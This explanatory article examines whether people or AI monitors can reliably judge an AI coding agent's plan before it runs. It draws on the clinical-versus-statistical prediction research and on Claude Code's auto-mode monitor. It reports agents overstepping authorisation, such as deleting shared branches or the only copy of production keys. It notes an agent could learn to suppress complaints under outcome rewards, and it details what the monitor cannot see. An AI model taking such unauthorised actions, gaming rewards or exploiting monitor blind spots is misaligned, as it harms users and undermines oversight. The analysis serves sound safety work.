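# Can overseers reliably judge an AI agent's plan before it is carried out?

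## What plan review is, and why it is a prediction

Plan review, or pre-execution review, means checking what an AI agent proposes to do before the agent does it. A reviewer, who may be a person or another AI model, reads the proposal and approves, changes or blocks it. Approving a plan involves predicting that carrying it out will go well. Psychologists have studied similar predictions since the 1920s, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. In those studies, simple statistical rules usually did at least as well as experts. How far these findings apply to AI agents is disputed, partly because a plan reviewer has to do more than predict.

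### Agents, plans and the places where review can occur

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an AI agent as a system of four parts: the model, the "harness" (the surrounding software that supplies tools, memory and permissions), the environment in which actions take effect, and the user or institution that delegates the task. The model chooses a step, the harness carries it out, the environment returns a result, and the model uses that result to choose the next step. A plan written at the start therefore leaves out anything the agent can only learn along the way.

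A plan describes the steps an agent proposes to take, and is written before the agent acts. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, has a plan mode in which the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, but ordinarily cannot edit source code until the user approves. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user can approve the plan and let the agent proceed under automatic checks, approve it but inspect each edit by hand, or send the agent back to keep planning. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. The coding agent of xAI, another AI company, has a similar step. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends using it for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, and skipping it for renames and obvious bug fixes.

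Review can also happen one command at a time, since a single proposed command is a one-step plan. In Claude Code's manual mode, a person answers a prompt before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In auto mode, a second AI model, here called a monitor, reviews these actions instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default for its Pro, Max and Team subscribers in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes it as the default for every subscription from version 2.1.283. For many programmers, a monitor rather than a person now usually reviews each command.

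The remaining opportunity for review comes during the run. Agents often hand parts of a job to subagents, which are further copies of the model. Claude Code's monitor checks the delegated task before a subagent starts, each action while it runs, and the full history of actions when it finishes. The final check happens too late to stop any of those actions, so it can only attach a warning to the results.

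According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of single permission prompts. Anthropic suspects that many users approve prompts by reflex, and paid testers in its own study did approve most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts. But the gap in rejection rates is weaker evidence of reflexive approval than it looks, because most single commands are routine, while users can object to many things in a plan that are unrelated to safety, such as a clumsy design. Anthropic also reports that users tend to want to exercise judgement most over the overall strategy, which would raise the rejection rate for plans even if everyone read every prompt carefully.

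### A short plan to delete some branches

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a small case adapted from the company's log of incidents. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in git, the system that most programmers use to track versions of their code. Developers keep branches on their own machines and on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by matching a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Had it written a plan first, the plan might have looked like this:

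1. List all branches, on this machine and on the shared server.
2. Mark as old every branch with no changes in the last 90 days.
3. Delete the marked branches on this machine.
4. Delete the marked branches on the shared server.

A reviewer has the user's request, these four lines, and perhaps some standing instructions for the project. The reviewer does not have the branch names unless the agent ran the first step while planning and included the result. The plan also does not show whether a branch holds work that exists nowhere else, whether a colleague on leave intends to come back to it, or whether an automated build depends on it. A human reviewer may happen to know some of this.

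An AI monitor may have less information than the agent it reviews. Claude Code's monitor receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's commands, except read-only lookups. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they cannot persuade the monitor to approve an action, and withholds the output of commands because hostile text in a file or web page could manipulate the monitor. As a result, the monitor cannot check whether a branch name in a delete command came from a real listing or was made up by the agent. Still, the monitor did worse on a test set of real overreaching actions when Anthropic put the explanations and outputs back in, so more information does not always help. Anthropic has since restored one piece of this information. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, the harness checks whether there is any and passes the result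 to the monitor.

A reviewer who waits also has more information. Just before the fourth step, the reviewer can read the actual list of branches, but by then the third step has already run.

The possible outcomes vary widely in severity. At worst, a colleague's unfinished work disappears from the server and nobody has another copy. A release might fail because the build can't find its branch. A milder outcome is that the team loses an hour restoring branches from somebody's laptop. If every old branch had already been merged into the main code, the deletion would do no harm.

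### Predicting harm and judging authorisation

Before approving a plan, a reviewer has to predict what will happen if it runs and how bad that would be, and separately judge whether the user authorised it. The reviewer can judge authorisation mostly from what the user has already written, but when the request is vague, they also have to guess what the user would have said if asked.

Whether an action is authorised and whether it is harmful are separate questions. If the user had written "delete everything older than 90 days, including on the server", and one of those branches held the only copy of a colleague's experiment, the deletion would be authorised but harmful. If the request were vague, as it actually was, but the old branches on the server were all obsolete, nobody would lose anything. The agent would still have done something the user may never have meant, since "clean up" could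 easily have referred to the user's own machine. Anthropic designed its monitor to block the deletion both because the request was vague and because the action was destructive and irreversible.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as "overeager" if the user's prompt does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something in the environment or reads from a location designated in advance as sensitive. An action can meet this definition without causing damage. In the paper's leading example, a user asks for a folder to be tidied, and three of four coding agents delete an old-looking file that is the only copy of the production passwords and keys. The researchers also ran Claude Code on pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user consented to. The agent overreached in 0.0% of runs with the statement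 and 17.1% without it. It was equally capable in both conditions, so the difference comes from having to infer permission.

Definitions of an unintended outcome vary somewhat. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test for harmful side effects in coding agents, counts an outcome as unintended if the user did not explicitly request it, a careful agent could have finished the task without it, and it violates a normal expectation of safety or context. For example, deleting temporary files that the task generated may be part of the request, but deleting unrelated files from the same folder goes beyond it. The criteria also exclude trivial outcomes, so what is nominally a test of intent also depends on a judgement about harm.

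A cleaner approach is to score how far an agent exceeded its mandate separately from the consequences. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) have an AI judge rate an agent's actions on two scales from 1 to 10, one for how far they went past the user's mandate and one for their consequences. Anthropic used a similar method to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. One scale measured severity, from 0 for a reversible change on the user's own machine, through 7 for something like deleting rows from a production database, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

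The separation matters in practice because a reviewer can forecast the damage correctly and misjudge the user's consent, or the reverse. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change awaiting review), and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the history on the server. A better forecast of the damage would not have corrected that error, though it would help with what Anthropic calls honest mistakes, where the agent believes that a shared branch is its own. Research on expert prediction bears directly on the forecast but is much less useful for deciding whether a user's request covers a particular action.

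### Holistic judgement, mechanical rules and monitors

A reviewer who reads the whole branch plan, thinks about the team and the request, and forms a view is using holistic judgement, which means weighing all the information about a case informally, without a fixed formula. Psychologists call this clinical prediction. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, contrast it with a formal, algorithmic procedure such as an equation. The two differ in how someone combines the data. Paul Meehl, the psychologist who made the controversy over the two methods central to his field, distinguished this from how someone gathers the data. Grove and Lloyd, in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, call this distinction crucial. A person can therefore collect the facts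 (say, that a branch belongs to somebody on leave) and still leave the verdict to a formula.

A mechanical rule is a fixed procedure that always gives the same answer for the same inputs. For example, "Block any deletion on the shared server unless the user named the branch" is a mechanical rule if a program applies it. Someone who adjusts the rule's answer by feel is using holistic judgement instead.

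A rule can meet this definition without being any good. Vrieze (2016) writes in *Clinstix*, a set of university lecture notes, that the algorithm is only "preferably" based on known relationships in the data. An outcome-fitted rule meets that condition because its weights or cut-offs come from records of how past cases turned out. To build one for branches, a company could collect several thousand past deletions, record which ones somebody later had to undo, and estimate how much each feature, such as unmerged work, a different author or a recent change, raised the risk. The rule would add up the weights for a new deletion and block it if the total exceeded some cut-off. The favourable record in psychology comes mainly from rules of this sort. A hand-written block list is mechanical but not fitted to outcomes, so that record does not automatically apply to it.

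Claude Code has both mechanical and holistic parts. If the user has set a rule to allow or deny a particular command, that rule usually decides immediately whether the command runs. The program then approves read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder, and sends everything else to the monitor. The monitor works from a long list of things to block, including the deletion of a lasting resource that the agent did not create in the session and the user did not name. A language model has to interpret this seemingly mechanical rule and decide, for example, whether "old branches" names anything. Anthropic acknowledges the difference between mechanical and interpreted rules when it tells users who want a hard guarantee to write a deny rule instead of stating a boundary in conversation.

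Monitors therefore don't fit fully on either side of the old debate between expert judgment and formulas. A monitor is software, and with its randomness switched off it may return the same verdict for the same input. Yet it weighs the whole case as a clinician would, without a formula fitted to the results of past reviews. Evidence that equations predict better than human experts doesn't show that they also predict better than monitors, and we can't assume a monitor is as accurate as an equation because it is software. A monitor could also supply data for a formula fitted to past outcomes, with its risk score as one input.

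Fitting a rule to outcomes is also different from rewarding an agent for outcomes. When a rule is fitted, past deletions determine the reviewer's cut-off and the agent doesn't change. Outcome-based reward makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever led to a high-scoring result, so an agent scored on having few old branches and no complaints might learn to suppress the complaints. The alternative, foresight approval, rewards an action only according to how good it looks to a reviewer beforehand. A company could, without contradiction, use an outcome-fitted rule to block commands while refusing to train its agent on outcomes.

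### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 plans, and someone can establish what each plan did or would have done. The counts here are invented.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocked | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| Approved | 10 | 931 | 941 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all plans that turn out to be harmful, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of harmful plans that the reviewer lets through, here 10 of 50, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless plans that the reviewer blocks, here 19 of 950, or 2%. Engineers often call the last two the false-negative and false-positive rates. Accuracy is a poor substitute because a reviewer who approved every plan would be right 95% of the time but miss every harmful one.

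The share of blocked plans that are harmful depends on the base rate, which is the share of all plans that are harmful. In the table, about two thirds of the blocked plans were harmful. If only 5 plans in 1,000 were harmful and the miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the reviewer would block 4 harmful plans and about 20 harmless ones, so about five blocks in six would be mistakes. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which whoever sets the cut-off has to weigh.

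Real records are harder to fill in because a blocked plan never runs, so nobody observes what it would have done. The word "harmful" can also blur the difference between whether an action does damage and whether it was authorised. Anthropic measured its monitor's misses on 52 real overreaching actions, drawn from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. When an employee refused an action, it had no outcome, so the label records a person's judgement. A miss rate from such data partly measures the monitor's agreement with people, which is reasonable to measure but is different from its ability to foresee damage.

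One position is that reviewers should rely on rules fitted to past outcomes wherever records exist, because such rules have matched or beaten expert judgement in most comparisons. A second is that a person or model should keep judging the whole case, because the decisive fact about a plan is often one that no rule covers. The third is that overseers should approve an agent's actions based on the consequences they foresee and not reward it for results, because a capable agent can learn to game the results.

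## The case for simple rules fitted to past outcomes

### Burgess's parole score

In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to find out which facts about a prisoner predicted whether he would get into trouble after release. He settled on 21, including age, type of offence, criminal record and work history. Burgess gave a man one point for each fact in his favour, such as having no previous offence or having once held a job, and added up the points, so every fact counted equally.

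The totals separated the men well at the extremes. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did. Burgess also had forecasts from prison psychiatrists, who had classed each man as likely to violate parole, unlikely to, or uncertain. Accounts agree on how often the psychiatrists were right but not on how often the score was. Recht, who puts the cut-off at ten favourable facts, gives one pair of hit rates, while Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a different pair from Meehl's book.

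| | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting violation |
|---|---:|---:|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score, according to Recht | 86% | 51% |
| Burgess's score, according to Meehl | 76% | 69% |

Both pairs of figures could be right. With a lower cut-off, Burgess would have predicted violation only for the men with the worst totals, so his predictions of violation would have been right more often and his predictions of success less often. Grove and Meehl describe the psychiatrists as slightly better than the score at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, which fits the 1954 figures. They also correct the number of men Burgess studied to 3,000, with 1,000 from each of three prisons, and the number of psychiatrists to three. On Meehl's figures, the score was not more accurate for both kinds of prediction. But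 the psychiatrists left many men undecided, presumably the hard cases, while the score gave a prediction for everyone.

The score was only partly fitted to outcomes. Experts judged which facts counted as favourable, and each fact had equal weight. Burgess used the parole records only afterwards, to tabulate how often men with each total had violated parole.

A few years later, *Prediction Methods and Parole* (Vold, 1931) applied Burgess's method to 1,192 Minnesota parolees, about 22% of whom had violated parole. Vold tabulated an "operating" group of 597 men separately from a "control" group of 595, much as an analyst today would hold back half the data to test a rule on fresh cases. Since 1911, the state's parole board had followed a written rule that listed a prisoner's conduct, history, character and crime as factors to consider but didn't specify how much each should count. Vold called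 the weighting "a changing and indefinite element" in the board's decisions. Someone who reviews an agent's plan with instructions to consider the request, the project and the danger, but no guidance on how to weigh them, is in much the same position.

### Meehl's question

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl generalized comparisons like Burgess's. He asked whether a specialist thinking a case over or a rule built from the frequencies of past outcomes would predict more accurately. The question was limited to decisions with only a few possible outcomes and a fixed set of relevant data. Both methods use the same data, and accuracy is averaged over many cases.

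The rule can use almost any data, including interview notes and a clinician's own impressions, if someone records them in a suitable form. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, also require that the rule's apparent accuracy not come from flukes in the cases used to build it. Researchers can meet this condition by testing the rule on new cases, giving every factor the same weight, or using a sample so large that flukes hardly matter. Burgess's study had equal weights and a large sample.

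These terms exclude much of what a plan reviewer does. They cover whether a deletion will cause damage that somebody has to repair, but not whether a plan is a sensible way to restructure a program. Meehl thought expert judgement indispensable for open-ended questions like the second. For the narrow questions, he concluded that the statistical rule would never do worse than the specialist. About 20 comparisons existed in 1954, and by Grove and Meehl's later count, the rule had equalled or beaten the specialist in all of them.

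### What the meta-analyses found

The largest test of that conclusion is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. Grove, Zald and colleagues published it in 2000 as *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. They looked for every English-language study since the 1920s that compared a human prediction with a mechanical one about health or human behaviour, and found 136, which contained 617 separate comparisons. The subjects ranged from medical diagnosis to parole violation and bankruptcy. In most of the studies the human judges had all the information used in the formula and more, and the formula never had more information than the judges.

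For each study, the researchers took the median difference between the two methods and converted it to a common scale. They counted one method as clearly more accurate only if the difference was at least 0.1 on that scale, roughly the gap between being right 50% of the time and 60%. Recht gives this margin as five percentage points, which is too low. The mechanical method was clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the human judges in 8, while the other 64 were close to ties. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, they were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies.

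Grove and Meehl think ties should count in favour of the rule, because a formula is generally cheaper to use than an expert. That seems right for plan review once someone has built the rule, since adding up a few numbers costs almost nothing. The eight human wins didn't cluster in any field or profession, and the judges' experience and training made little difference. So the record gives little support to the idea that formulas can replace novice reviewers but not senior ones.

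A second meta-analysis, by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, examined predictions by mental health practitioners. It drew 92 effect sizes from 67 studies published over 56 years. In the most rigorous group of studies, which supplied 48 of them, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than clinical ones. Recht reports that 52% of these 48 effect sizes favoured the statistical method, 38% showed similar performance and 10% favoured the clinician.

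*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared experts' predictions with those of formulas in hiring and university admissions. It pooled 25 samples from 17 studies and measured how strongly each method's predictions correlated with later outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Many of the experts knew the job and the organisation well, and they often had more information about the candidate than the formula used.

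| Outcome | Experts | Formula | Formula, new sample |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Job performance | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Job advancement | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| Grade average | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic outcomes | .46 | .47 | .46 |

Kuncel and colleagues emphasise the middle column of figures, in which the formula predicts job performance more than 50% better than the experts do. Those figures estimate what the formula could achieve as more data refined its weights. The last column estimates how well a formula fitted to one sample would predict outcomes in the next. There, the formula's advantage falls to about 43% for job performance and disappears for two of the five outcomes, though it never does worse than the experts. A company with a modest record of past deletions should expect results closer to the last column.

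More recent evidence from medicine is less favourable. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies that compared doctors' judgement with statistical models at predicting patients' outcomes. They looked mainly at discrimination, which is how well a forecaster's scores separate patients who have the outcome from those who don't. Of 124 comparisons, 46.7% showed no significant difference, 25% favoured the models and 28.2% favoured the doctors. The comparisons came from only 29 studies, so a few studies that reported many measurements could have skewed the count, but the result is still hard to reconcile with Meehl's "never worse". The models did better in the four studies that compared calibration, which is whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

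Defenders of rules can partly explain why doctors sometimes predict better than a rule. Dawes and colleagues discuss a study in which an intensive-care specialist predicted better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. The specialist had examined the patients and may have noticed things that the system had no way to record. A later version, APACHE-III, outperformed intensive-care specialists at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital. On this view, when an expert does better because of extra information, that information should be added to the rule, which is possible only if someone can say what the expert noticed.

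### Why a formula can beat the person who knows more

A later parole study that Dawes and colleagues describe shows how weak expert forecasts can be. In Pennsylvania in 1977 and 1978, interviewers questioned 1,035 inmates and rated their prospects. The parole board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of the 743 cases it finally decided. About a quarter of the parolees failed within a year of release, and none of the interviewers' ratings had a correlation above .06 with any of the outcomes. A formula using three facts (type of offence, number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules) had a correlation of .22. Dawes and colleagues admit that this is still a poor forecast, but the interviewers had the same facts and their ratings predicted almost nothing.

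The usual explanation is that reviewers are inconsistent in how they weigh facts. Suppose a reviewer generally worries twice as much about a shared server as about an unfamiliar author, but on one plan she barely considers the server because the author's name has caught her attention. If these departures from her usual weights reflected real insight, they would make her more accurate. Psychologists have tested this by separating judges' predictions into a part that fixed weights can reproduce, a part that reflects consistent reactions to particular combinations of facts, and random variation. Dawes and colleagues report that only the first part correlates with what happens.

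A formula that applies the average weights behind an expert's past judgements predicts outcomes better than the expert does. Kuncel and colleagues call this one of the most striking findings in the field. The formula's only advantage is that it applies the expert's own policy every time.

Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that the exact weights in a formula matter less than one might expect. Suppose two unrelated factors are measured on the same scale, and the ideal formula gives one twice the weight of the other. Weighting them equally produces a score that correlates .95 with the ideal score. If the ideal score correlates .50 with the outcome, the equal-weight score correlates about .47. When the factors tend to rise and fall together, even less is lost. Getting the direction of a factor wrong does more damage. If the equal-weight formula subtracts the lesser factor instead of adding it, the correlation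 with the outcome drops to about .16.

A useful rule needs the right factors, each counted in the right direction, but not precise weights. Neumann et al. (2021) give the example of adding a test score, a grade and an interview rating with equal weight, and note that weights can also come from earlier research or from experts. In Grove and colleagues' meta-analysis, however, the best results came from formulas with fitted weights, and plain sums did less well. A reasonable approach is therefore to start with equal weights and switch to fitted weights once there are enough records.

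### Recht's derivation

Recht goes further and argues that, on the terms Meehl set for the comparison, the statistical rule beats human judgment almost by definition. His proof adapts a standard argument from decision theory and applies equally to predictions about plans and predictions about prisoners.

Let *y* be 1 if a plan causes harm and 0 if it doesn't, and let *x* be everything recorded about the plan before it is carried out. The reviewer makes a prediction *p*. A scoring rule *S*(*p*, *y*), chosen in advance, gives the penalty for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*. The reviewer's score is the average penalty over all *N* plans, and lower is better.

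Now put plans with identical data into the same group. Nothing on record distinguishes them, so Meehl's terms require the same prediction for each. Suppose that group *x* contains *n*ₓ plans and that a share *q*ₓ of them turn out to be harmful. The reviewer then pays *S*(*p*ₓ, 1) on that share and *S*(*p*ₓ, 0) on the rest. Adding up the groups gives:

average penalty = Σₓ (*n*ₓ / *N*) × [ *q*ₓ *S*(*p*ₓ, 1) + (1 − *q*ₓ) *S*(*p*ₓ, 0) ]

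Each group's prediction appears only in that group's bracket, so the reviewer can find the best prediction for each group separately. The only other terms in the bracket are the group's outcome rate and the scoring rule, so the best prediction depends only on those two, however experienced the reviewer is.

With squared error, also known as the Brier score, the penalty is (*p* − *y*)². Dropping the subscripts, the bracket becomes:

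*q*(*p* − 1)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The reviewer can't change the last term, and the squared term is zero when *p* = *q*, so the best prediction is the share of plans in the group that turn out to be harmful. If that share is 12%, a reviewer who always predicts 12% has an average penalty of 0.1056. Suppose another reviewer predicts 2% for half the plans and 22% for the other half, for reasons unrelated to what the plans do. Their predictions also average 12%, but the inconsistency adds 0.01 to their average penalty, raising it to 0.1156.

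A different scoring rule gives a different answer from the same inputs. Suppose the reviewer must either approve or block a plan, and that approving a harmful plan counts as a loss of 20 while blocking a harmless one counts as a loss of 1. If *q* is the probability that the plan is harmful, the expected loss is 20*q* from approving and 1 − *q* from blocking, so the reviewer should block whenever *q* is above 1/21, or about 4.8%.

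The weak point is that someone has to estimate *q* from past cases and assume that future ones will resemble them. Groups of exactly matching cases are also too small to give reliable rates. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no facts allow for 2,097,152 combinations, and he had 3,000 men. He added up the facts instead, which left 22 possible totals, each covering men with quite different histories. Recht's proof is about an ideal table with a reliable rate for every combination, so it doesn't guarantee that a crude score will beat a person. The evidence that crude scores usually match or beat people comes from the meta-analyses. The proof also assumes that the record contains everything relevant, which fails when a reviewer notices a rare, decisive fact outside it. Recht himself thinks that Meehl's terms leave out much of what matters in real decisions.

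### A score for the branch plan

Burgess's method is easy to apply to the plan for deleting old branches. The score below gives one point for each of six warning signs. The signs and their equal weights are invented for illustration, and a real rule would need data on how past deletions turned out.

| Warning sign | Step 3: delete on this machine | Step 4: delete on the shared server |
|---|---:|---:|
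| Nobody can easily undo the step | 0 | 1 |
| Other people use the resource | 0 | 1 |
| The user did not name the target | 1 | 1 |
| The agent did not create the target | 1 | 1 |
| The agent chose targets by date or pattern | 1 | 1 |
| A target contains unmerged work | unknown | unknown |
| Total so far | 3 | 5 |

The first row assumes that the server still has copies when the third step runs. A reviewer can fill in every row but the last from the plan, the request and general knowledge of the project. A program would have to look at the branches to fill in the last row.

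Nobody can interpret a total of 5 until someone connects it to outcomes. Suppose the company has records of 5,950 past deletions and knows which ones somebody later had to repair. These counts are invented too.

| Score | Past deletions | Later repaired | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–1 | 4,000 | 8 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 1,500 | 30 | 2% |
| 4–5 | 400 | 48 | 12% |
| 6 | 50 | 15 | 30% |

With the 4.8% cut-off from the earlier example, the rule would allow the third step at 2% and block the fourth at 12%. If the program then found unmerged work among the local branches, the third step's score would rise to 4 points and the rule would block it too. The user could see exactly which fact changed the decision, which is often difficult when a reviewer just has a bad feeling about a plan.

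Some of the most useful warning signs may need judgement to detect. A program can check whether the user typed a branch's name, but not whether the user meant "clean up" to include the server. The psychological studies suggest having a person or a monitor make such judgements and a formula combine them. In one study that Dawes and colleagues describe, pathologists examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated each on nine features, and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine ratings predicted survival modestly, so the pathologists had picked up useful information that was lost when they combined it themselves.

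A cautious company might use the score only as a screen and send plans with middling scores to a person. Dawes tried something similar with applicants to a graduate programme in psychology. He found that a cut-off on grades and test scores could have removed 55% of the applicants the admissions committee rejected, without losing any it accepted. The next year he told his colleagues they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but secretly included some below it who seemed to have special strengths. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. This shows that the cut-off agreed with the committee, but not that either was right about who would do well.

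By 1993, researchers had tried letting people see a rule's score and then correct it in only a few settings. In those settings, according to Dawes and colleagues, the corrected predictions were less accurate than the score alone. In one experiment, people tried to pick the winners of a baseball award after being told, correctly, that a simple rule based on team standings was right 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they followed the rule less often, and both groups did worse than the rule.

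Meehl suggested keeping count of how often experts are right when they insist that a case is different. A company could do this with its plan reviewers, and let them overrule the score only if their past exceptions turned out well. But the count could include only plans that reviewers approved against the score, because blocked plans never run.

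## The case for judging the whole case

Defenders of holistic judgement can accept that rules do better on average and still object to letting a rule decide whether a plan is acceptable. Every rule leaves out some facts, and occasionally one of those facts is decisive. A person who looks at the whole case has at least some chance of noticing it.

### The professor's broken leg

In an example from Meehl himself, a sociologist has a formula that predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given night, and it gives a certain professor a probability of .84 for Friday. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone would then disregard the formula. Psychologists now use the term "broken-leg case" for any case where a rare fact that the formula leaves out is decisive.

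Grove and Meehl favour rules, but they reject the argument that such facts are too rare to matter. A wrong guess matters to the person concerned, however unusual the reason for it. There may also be so many different rare facts that together they affect a sizable share of cases.

In plan review, a scoring rule can miss a decisive fact that a reviewer might know. Suppose an agent deletes finished branches from a team's shared server every Friday. The user names the branches, and developers normally keep copies on their own machines, so a mistake is easy to undo. This week the list includes a branch with a colleague's unmerged work. On the invented six-point score from the previous section, deleting it gets 3 points: other people use the server, the agent did not create the branch, and the branch contains unmerged work. The rule estimates the risk at 2% and allows the deletion. But the colleague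 lost her laptop on Tuesday, so the only copy of her work is now on the server. A reviewer who had heard about the laptop would block the plan.

### Meehl's reply

Meehl did not deny that clinicians notice things like this, so he wanted someone to count how often their exceptions turned out right.

Grove and Meehl think the existing studies already give a rough count. Suppose a reviewer and a rule each label every plan harmful or harmless. Where they agree, they are equally accurate, so any difference between them comes from the plans on which they disagree. If they disagree on a share *d* of plans, and the reviewer is right on a share *h* of those, the reviewer's accuracy minus the rule's is:

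*dh* − *d*(1 − *h*) = *d*(2*h* − 1)

This is positive only if *h* is more than one half. Experts seldom beat rules overall, so Grove and Meehl infer that experts are usually wrong when they depart from the rule.

They also see a gap in this argument. A reviewer who weighs the ordinary facts inconsistently will also depart from the rule, so many departures may have nothing to do with a special fact. In the invented example below, a reviewer departs from the rule on 100 plans.

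| Reason for departing | Plans | Reviewer right | Rule right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A special fact | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Inconsistent weighing | 80 | 32 | 48 |
| Total | 100 | 48 | 52 |

The reviewer's exceptions for special facts put her 12 plans ahead of the rule, but her other judgments put her 16 behind, so she finishes four behind. If her employer banned only the exceptions, she would finish 16 behind. She would beat the rule by 12 if she followed it on every plan except the 20 with special facts. Grove and Meehl therefore suggest that experts follow the rule by default and set a high threshold for overruling it. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether this works.

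This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad, which is a poor assumption for plan review. If approving a harmful plan is 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, as in the earlier example, blocking is the better choice whenever the chance of harm is above about 4.8%. A reviewer who blocks plans that the rule would allow could be wrong nine times in ten and still prevent more harm than her mistakes cause. Approving plans that the rule would block is much harder to justify, because she would have to be right more than 95% of the time. It therefore makes sense to give reviewers much more freedom to block against the rule than to approve against it.

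Grove and Meehl also explain why the hip cast is convincing. Anyone can verify that the professor is wearing one, and everyone knows that it limits his mobility. When a parole board makes an exception because a prisoner seems to have changed, both the fact and its connection to the outcome are doubtful. By this test, the defenders of judging the whole case have a stronger argument in software than in psychiatry. A reviewer can check whether another copy of the branch exists, and deleting the only copy certainly destroys it. But when a reviewer blocks a plan because it feels rushed, the fact and its connection to the outcome are much more doubtful, as they are for the parole board.

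### When to trust a reviewer's intuition

Psychologists who study expertise fall roughly into two camps. Gary Klein spent much of his career studying people whose intuitions work, such as fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman spent much of his documenting intuitions that fail. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reports that after several years of trying to map their disagreement, they mostly agreed. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a wider consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but develops only under particular conditions.

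The fire commanders Klein studied rarely compared options. They usually thought of a single course of action, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they saw a problem. Nurses in a unit for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Kahneman and Klein explain this kind of skill as recognition, in which the expert has seen the pattern before and recalls the answer from memory.

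Recognition requires stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next, as well as long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do, even though statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

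Approving an agent's plans partly meets the first condition. Commands have documented effects, and a forced overwrite of a branch's history does the same thing every time. An experienced programmer can reasonably claim to recognise a dangerous command on sight. It is harder to tell whether anybody will miss a particular branch, because that depends on people's intentions and on whether copies exist elsewhere, which the plan may not show.

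Plan review does badly on the second condition because reviewers get plenty of practice but little useful feedback. If a reviewer approves the deletion of a branch, the terminal shows within a second that the branch is gone, but this confirms only that the command worked. A colleague who needed the branch may discover the loss three weeks later and never find out who approved the deletion. If the reviewer blocks the deletion, nothing happens, and she can go on believing that she prevented a disaster.

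Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for settings where people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had intuitions about which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked them by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and made his predictions come true by infecting the patients. Plan review is less misleading than that, but a reviewer who gets no feedback after each decision could easily become more confident without becoming more accurate.

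Skill can also vary within one job. Kahneman and Klein say that auditors may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A plan reviewer will probably learn to recognise commands that fail, because the error message appears immediately, but not commands that do damage later. Her success with the first kind may make her overconfident about the second.

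An experiment on predicting crime supports the emphasis on feedback. An earlier study had found that ordinary people, given short descriptions of defendants and told after each prediction whether they had been right, predicted who would reoffend about as well as an algorithm did. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms outperformed people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants received no immediate feedback. The algorithms also did better than people when the descriptions included more risk factors, which counts against the view that people mainly need more information.

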